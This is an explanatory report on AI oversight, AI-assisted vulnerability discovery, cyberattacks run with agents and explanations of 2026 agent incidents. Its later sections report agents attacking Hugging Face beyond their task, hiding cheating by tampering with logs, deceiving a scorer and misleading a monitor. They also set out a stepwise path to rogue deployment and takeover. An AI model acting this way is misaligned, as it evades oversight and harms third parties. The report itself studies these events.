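| What METR concluded | The risk was low, but the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

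With better access, METR still agreed about the overall risk but questioned whether Anthropic's early warning should already have gone off. The two reviews examined different dangers, so comparing them can't show what METR would have concluded about misalignment with better access.

Giving the reviewer more access also didn't necessarily give the public more evidence. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

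The amount of redaction may have more to do with the subject than with the level of access, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

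*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing evidence matters more at this stage than verifying companies' claims. Cotra considers most of those claims too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and thinks outside investigators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Publishing it would let people judge the evaluators and let developers learn from each other's safety work. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Her argument counts against Anthropic's redactions in November, although information that helps a rival improve its monitoring may sometimes also help it build a stronger model.

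*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would probably disqualify METR.

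The October review is some evidence that METR doesn't go easy on Anthropic. METR called the company's evidence far from adequate, and Anthropic let it publish this criticism when it could have stopped it. One published review can't show how METR would behave in a worse dispute, though. METR can report that Anthropic's monitoring is weak, but it has no authority to make the company improve it or delay a model, which is one reason some people want outside testing to be compulsory.

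## Software flaws found faster than they are fixed

Sandboxes, access limits and stop buttons are software too, and nearly all software has flaws. Many are programming mistakes that have been in the code for years. Others appear when a company keeps running an old version of a program, sets up a system carelessly or leaves a password where strangers can read it. The furniture retailer's engineer wrote only a small part of her shop's code. The rest is components that thousands of other sites also use, so one mistake in a component can expose every site that uses it.

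Finding software flaws used to be slow, because a skilled person had to read the code, suspect a problem and then show that it was real. AI models can now do much of that work, on far more code than any team could read. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. A newly recorded flaw may be an old one that nobody had noticed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software got worse.

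### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software normally reports it privately to the maintainers, so that they can fix it before criminals learn of it. The finder usually also sets aime limit, known as the disclosure window, after which they will publish the details. The maintainers have to confirm the flaw, decide how serious it is, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the new version.

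AI has sped up finding and reporting software flaws much more than checking and fixing them. PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, has a small security team of volunteers and paid developers. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that between July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. An OpenAI model helps test reports and group related ones, but a person decides how serious each flaw is and writes or reviews every fix. AI has made reports much easier to write, but ruling out a false one still takes the team as long as confirming a real one.

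### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help organisations find and repair flaws in important software. About 50 partners initially had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic then admitted more organisations. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

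Outsiders can't measure most of what the partners achieved, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing who or what found the flaw. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and publishes figures for that work. The table shows the status of those findings as of 2 November, from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Step | Who has to act | Findings that had got this far |
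|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Mainly the model | 37,966 |
| Outside review | Six security firms | 6,376, of which they judged 6,009 to be real |
| Private report | Anthropic and the firms | 5,087, including 3,225 that skipped the outside review |
| Reply | The software's maintainers | 3,635 |
| Release of a fix | The maintainers | 629 |
| Installation | Everyone who runs the software | Unknown |

The firms had reviewed only about one finding in six, and Anthropic calls this human work "the rate limiting step". More reviewers would not be enough, though. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported, and its *About this dashboard* explains that staff consider how many reports a project already has before sending more. Maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

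That share has improved since 22 May, when maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures from that date. But over the same period, the number of unfixed reported flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. For every fix maintainers released, Anthropic sent them six or seven new reports.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counted only 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings, and just 15 of those were new since early September. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers and had yet to report 193. The remaining 2,073 entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

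The figure of 217 probably understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whereas the 217 depends on the status shown in the ledger. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger is incomplete. It is also unfair to divide the fixes by all 37,966 findings, as VulnCheck invites readers to do in its summary, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in the figures.

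VulnCheck's criticism of the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends findings to projects that sign up, without human review. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had examined 25 of its reports. They rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws. The outside firms had judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's 94% figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, but skipping the review evidently also leaves maintainers with more false reports to read.

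Sending fewer, better reports may help. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each checked and accompanied by a demonstration that maintainers can repeat, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic would struggle to match that because it was dealing with 680 projects, and the human checking that makes such reports useful is already delaying its own findings.

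### Discovery and danger

Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. Clubic reports that the share has stayed near 1.4%, and VulnCheck found known attacks using only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. A flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can reach it, use it reliably and gain something from it. A flaw in a component that the retailer's shop has installed but never runs may be harmless. People and models can also disagree about severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

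Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited rises with the total. Of 100,000 flaws, 1.4% is about 1,400. If the share was the same in 2025, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled. The share also counts only attacks that someone noticed. Some flaws go unexploited because maintainers fix them in time, so the two known attacks don't show that Anthropic's other 440 were harmless.

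A flaw can also become more dangerous without any change to the software when someone works out how to exploit it, as happened with PHP.

### The PHP emergency

In 2024, a developer fixing another problem in PHP found the first signs of a serious flaw. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), people suspected that an attacker could use it, but nobody found a way. Every fix they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the security team needed consensus to choose one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

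The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026, with funding from OpenAI and help from GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 August, Calif reported that an outsider could use a flaw in PHP to run programs on other people's servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. Fixing the flaw became the PHP Foundation's top security priority, and staff eventually worked through weekends.

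PHP planned to release fixes for this and a related flaw on 22 October. Two days earlier, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that cyber agencies in the EU and UK advised organisations to take systems offline. Some websites went offline before a fix was available. PHP brought the release forward to 21 October, less than a day after the leak and 71 days after Calif's report. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable packages.

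One supplier, Chainguard, shipped the fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* and considers the release the wrong decision. An early fix protects the supplier's customers, but it can help an attacker find the flaw while everyone else is still waiting for a fix.

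Even then, many organisations couldn't update immediately. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. PHP also runs inside products such as routers and storage devices, whose owners may not know it is there.

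Arghire dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release, but attempted attacks do not always succeed. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Adrian Sanabria, writing on Substack at about that time, had seen no evidence of real breaches. He thought the flaws were hard to use and that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

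Another PHP flaw became public two days after the emergency release, and its fix was not due until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The November release fixed seven critical flaws, including one that the October repair had not fully closed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). An engineer who had updated her shop promptly in October therefore had to update it again.

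In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the response had been an overreaction. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't show whether it was, because taking sites offline and updating them quickly may have prevented the attacks, or the flaws may have been too difficult for most criminals to use in the time they had.

### Whether defenders stay ahead

OpenAI regards the PHP case as evidence of a "Defender's Window", a period in which AI finds major flaws before criminals do. There are good reasons for this view. The flaw existed whether or not anyone looked for it, and PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years without fixing it. The AI-assisted audit showed them how dangerous it was and gave them a reason to finish fixing it.

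But other people can use AI to look for the same flaws. Calif used only generally available models and thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Three teams reported the same problem within two weeks, while the repair took ten weeks. Criminals may have been slower than these specialists, but maintainers can't rely on that.

Anthropic has also seen different people finding the same flaw more often. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that the company will cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027. PHP's repair would have missed a 30-day deadline by almost six weeks. Anthropic will allow more time for some software that is hard to update, and will supply a fix or temporary protection where possible. Without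 that help, a shorter deadline could make more flaws public before anyone has repaired them.

Finding flaws earlier helps defenders if they can repair the software and install the fix before someone else uses the flaw. More reports don't help if the urgent ones get lost among them. The backlog now includes flaws in software that connects AI agents to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers found dozens of flaws in software built around a standard that Anthropic introduced for making these connections. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had made public, but many of the others had not yet been fixed.

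Any sufficiently capable agent can exploit an unrepaired flaw, whether a criminal is directing the agent or its supervisor has stopped paying attention. OpenAI's agents took over an internal software service to reach the internet, though nobody had asked them to take it over. Faster repairs would therefore also make access limits and sandboxes more reliable, even if supervisors got no better at judging what agents do.

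The furniture retailer's engineer could shorten the last step by letting her agent install security fixes as soon as they come out. But she would then be accepting unchecked changes to the live shop, and a supply-chain attack can look like an ordinary update. For most fixes, she could keep trying them on the test copy and approving them herself. In an emergency like PHP's, even a few hours' wait for her approval could be too long, and she might do better to take the shop offline until she has read the change.

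## Cyberattacks run by people with AI agents

An agent can carry out an attack with little human supervision because it has gone beyond its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, or because a person told it to attack and left it to do most of the work. In the second case, the person in charge of the agent does not want to stop it, so any useful oversight has to come from someone else, such as the company that runs the model or the people defending the target.

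### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the targets were in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, from scouting the targets to collecting their data, but confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

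People still made perhaps four to six critical decisions in a campaign, so the share of the work that Claude did is a poor measure of who was in control. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in and the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. This arrangement resembles the tiered approvals that AWS recommends to its customers.

The attackers also had trouble checking their agent's work. Claude sometimes reported having credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. But such mistakes harm an attacker much less than they would harm the furniture retailer. An attacker can try a stolen password and move on if it fails, and a few successes in 30 attempts may be enough. The retailer's engineer can't accept an agent that breaks the shop in most of its updates.

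Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated, banned the accounts involved, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could do this because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls. If the attackers had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no developer would have seen their activity or had an account to ban.

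Some outside experts doubted Anthropic's account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group questioned how attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Other specialists complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces they could use to check its claims.

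Later tests suggest that Anthropic and its critics could both be partly right. AISI tested seven models, the newest from February 2026, on a simulated attack against a weakly defended company network. The best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. A model of that generation could plausibly do most of the work in a real attack, but would probably have needed people to finish it. The attack Anthropic reported might have failed without the 10–20% of the work it attributed to people.

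### Simulated attacks without human help

That test, called The Last Ones, measures whether an agent can carry out a whole attack unaided. Success at separate hacking tasks is weaker evidence, because a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The same model was the first to finish The Last Ones. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it did so in only three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

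The table also includes results from two other ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The later results for Mythos Preview and the result for GPT-5.5 come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and press accounts of it.

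| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

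With ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. The results for Zero Energy are much clearer. A model with a 75% chance of success per run would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on others.

AISI had planted a route for the agents to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, where it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The range took five months to build, and AISI had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Its median success took 15.4 hours and cost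 $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

An attack of median length that began when the retailer's staff went home at 6 p.m. would end at about 9:24 the next morning. At $168 an attempt, trying a hundred networks would cost about $17,000, and if one attempt in twenty succeeded, each success would cost about $3,400. That figure leaves out the attacker's other expenses. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards that the public version has.

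The biggest limitation is that nobody was defending the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and that no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had described a similar gap in its earlier ranges, where agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

An agent that can fail without consequences can keep trying. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent fails half its tries at each step. With unlimited tries, it will eventually finish, after about 32 failures on average. If a security team noticed one in ten failures and stopped the attack immediately, the agent would finish only about 5% of the time.

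AI models may also be improving more slowly at evading defenders than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a success rate of 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

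Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as warning against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". AISI, though, regards its findings as a minimum. Larger budgets, better tools or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, and the 2025 campaign had people guiding it.

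### Reports of attacks in autumn 2026

These tests show what models can do, but not how often criminals use them. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not at that time seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws.

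Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible because the attacks it described used familiar weaknesses, not the newly discovered flaws. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using AI tools originally built for authorised security testing. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network.

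The evidence that AI was involved in these attacks is fairly strong. The NCSC helps organisations respond to incidents, one of its incident handlers co-wrote the warning, and the agency could name the tools involved. It was much less specific about scale. It didn't give counts of attacks before and after September, so the "marked" increase could mean 20% more or ten times as many. Some of the increase could also come from investigators getting better at recognising AI tools.

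According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access, whatever tools the intruders used. One break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports. The figures are good evidence that reported breaches rose sharply, but only suggestive evidence that AI was the reason.

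On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. Its announcement uses the term "super intelligence", which an executive order requires in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The term doesn't mean that the attackers have AI far beyond human ability. The FBI named no victims or culprits. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

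*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and technical traces of ARTEX, a tool that the NCSC had also named as the most prominent. A company that finds these traces in its records has reason to think that an attacker used the tool, though the traces may not show how much a person was directing it.

Press accounts differ on how much people direct these attacks. Faisal (2026), in *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government*, describes attacks "almost entirely on autopilot", whereas Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) notes that people direct the tools. Both descriptions would fit the 2025 campaign.

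The autumn attacks also show the limits of the oversight that worked against that campaign. The NCSC attributes the attackers' low costs largely to the wide availability of these tools, combined with cheap open models or access to commercial models through illegal resellers. Bans can't stop people who use open models. A developer can still detect misuse through a reseller, but a ban may close the reseller's account and leave the attackers free to buy access elsewhere.

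### A company's own AI tool

Attackers can also exploit an AI tool that a company runs itself. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism (November 2026) reports that Binance's investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

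The AI tool involved in the Binance theft was one of the company's own. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the victim's AI was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. They may still have used it elsewhere, but his account is a good reason not to count the theft as an attack run mainly by an agent.

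The theft fits neither of the two kinds of unsupervised attack, because the agent doesn't need to exceed the access its owner gave it, and the attacker doesn't need to bring their own agent. If the furniture retailer's agent has the credentials to change the live shop, someone who takes control of the agent can change the shop too. Each action might look like normal work in the transcript, because the agent has permission to take it. Alignment may not help much either if the agent can't tell its owner's instructions from an intruder's.

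Limiting the agent to the test copy and requiring someone outside the tool's control to approve the most serious actions would still help. According to Constantin, the FBI recommends that organisations contain AI attacks automatically but have people approve payments. This division is sensible because a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover, while cutting off a server by mistake may interrupt business for a few hours. Containment also has to be fast, but most payments can wait a few minutes.

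### How much ordinary good practice can prevent

The NCSC found that the AI tools used in the autumn attacks gave attackers nothing a typical criminal couldn't already get, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. AI tools search faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, so they can find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Removing the key prevents the attack whether a person or an agent is looking for it.

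The tools also generate a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them easy to detect. The agency cautions that future tools may be stealthier. Its conclusion might also be too optimistic about the present, because an agency is more likely to hear about attacks that are easy to detect. If a few attackers are already using AI carefully, their attacks could be missing from the evidence.

Good practice has also become more demanding. On 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC called on organisations to respond to the results from Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC wants them to take whatever they can off the internet, install security fixes within hours instead of days, and replace old systems they can't monitor or repair. It considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The retailer's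 engineer could disconnect an old test server this afternoon, but thousands of reported flaws still have no fix for her to install.

Zero Energy followed many of these practices, but the agents still got in. A security team might have stopped them. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects defenders could detect such attacks, but a small retailer with nobody on duty at night might read the alerts too late.

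Defenders can use AI too, but David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects it to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by about four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to become about as good at hacking as the Astra models during 2027. Attackers will then be able to run agents this capable on their own computers, without any developer's filters or monitors.

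## How the incidents are explained

Specialists disagree about why the 2026 incidents happened, even when they agree on what happened. Many security practitioners think developers neglected basic precautions. Many alignment researchers think training is producing models whose misconduct will become harder to detect and correct. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the incidents are mainly a security problem, but one that established methods don't fully solve. Before the incidents, the two computer scientists had argued that AI is a "normal technology" that society can manage much as it has managed earlier ones.

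| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Developers neglected precautions | Developers that take ordinary precautions will have few serious incidents, even with much stronger models |
| Alignment is failing | Incidents will continue despite better security, and agents will hide them better |
| Security for AI agents is unfinished | Known methods will contain today's agents, but stronger agents will get past them unless research keeps up |

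### Neglected precautions

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the programmer Willison (2026) was puzzled that the company hadn't noticed the problem with its sandboxes. He also relayed the commentator Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face runs models and code from strangers, which gives an intruder far more openings than most companies do. Breaking into it is therefore weaker evidence of exceptional skill than it might seem. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, most of the technology industry outside AI blames the incidents on ineptitude and negligence.

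Much of the record supports this view. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its agents' reasoning, Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, and AISI had no monitoring designed for its test. Ordinary precautions can also stop attacks that people run with AI. A security executive described one such case to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An AI system tried thousands of passwords at a Mexican water utility and failed because the utility had changed the default ones.

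Neglect explains why an agent was able to attack, but not why it tried. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Both faced the same precautions, so the difference must come from the models, even if Opus 5.5 behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

This explanation is also hard to disprove, because someone can name a missed precaution after almost any break-in. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached the internet despite the security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face incident. A practitioner can fairly say that the gap in the network and the failed shutdown were ordinary engineering faults. But it matters more whether developers can find such gaps beforehand, and OpenAI missed this one even though it had good reason to look.

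### Models that are harder to correct

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave the alignment researchers' case at the same hearing. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) argues that capabilities are outpacing alignment and that the tools for detecting misaligned models are getting worse. His main concern is scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. One senator asked how far away models were from communicating in a form people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than readable English. Developers could train other models to translate, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

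Other former insiders doubt that today's fixes will last. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports testimony to the New York City Council that safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later". In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimates a roughly 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Those companies would then have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on AI-written explanations to follow what was happening.

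This account explains the behaviour that neglect does not. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that the agents had also spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

The evidence that models are becoming harder to correct is mixed. In AISI's scenarios, each new OpenAI model attacked more often than the last, but Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. Test awareness may account for some of that fall, but anyone who expects models to become steadily harder to correct still has to explain it. The agents' conduct at Hugging Face also only partly fits scheming. They were willing to deceive the scorer, but they did so to pass the test OpenAI had given them.

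### How close the agents came to a takeover

Cotra (2026), one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal view of how far agents had come, not an estimate of how likely a takeover was.

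In the typical earlier case, a single agent changed a test so that it would pass. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Two days after publishing, Cotra added an explanation of how another jump of that size could lead to a takeover. Agents would first establish a rogue deployment, in which they keep running inside an AI company without its permission. They would weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and gradually gain control over how the company built later ones. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those models, the agents might then be able to seize power. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

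Kapoor and Narayanan are much less alarmed by the same events. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they also compromised credentials on four other platforms, which is serious but far from controlling a company.

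Cotra had already answered part of this by arguing that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and could easily have hidden better from people if they had tried. The investigators did find that agents rarely thought about hiding from people, so their clumsiness is weak evidence of how well they could hide. It also doesn't show that they would have succeeded. "50% of the way" means little unless we know how hard the remaining steps are. Keeping a hidden deployment running for months while staff search for it may be much harder than anything the agents did in July.

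### Security that still needs research

Kapoor and Narayanan use the term AI control for security against a developer's own agents. Control is meant to limit the damage an agent can do even if its alignment is poor. They think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling stronger agents will take more research, better tools and companies that use them. They also expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

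OpenAI's replays support their view of the known methods, since its usual monitors would have raised the alarm before the break-in. Their emphasis on how companies are run fits the events of 27 June, when an alert worked but staff misjudged it. Their preference for control over alignment is less convincing, because Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Poor alignment can therefore weaken the control meant to compensate for it.

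They reject the idea that an agent outside its developer's control is inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific dangers. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out by themselves.

The essay also lists what the two got wrong. They paid too little attention to the risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in a field like hacking. The first two mistakes are large, because most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests that lacked basic precautions.

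They think their continuity hypothesis held up. Under this hypothesis, AI's abilities and dangers grow gradually enough for people to see warning signs before a disaster. They point to the fierce public reaction to relatively small harms. But the public often saw the signs late. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. In May, OpenAI agents turned a German website into a message board, and Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew for weeks and "kept it under wraps". Gradual progress gives people time to react only if someone notices the incidents and discloses them.

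### Containment and liability

If poor security caused the incidents, the obvious remedy is stronger containment. OpenAI and Anthropic have already cut off internet access for much of their riskiest work, but they did so voluntarily and could reverse the decision if isolation slowed them down. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Customers also want agents that can go online. The furniture retailer's agent, for example, has to fetch components, so its developer can't rely on isolation once the model is on sale.

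Liability would give developers a financial reason to take precautions. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, put it as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that existing laws on negligence and defective products might already apply, but he expects confusing court decisions without a new statute. Criminal law fits less well because it traditionally requires proof of human intent. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if it wasn't careless. That proposal probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

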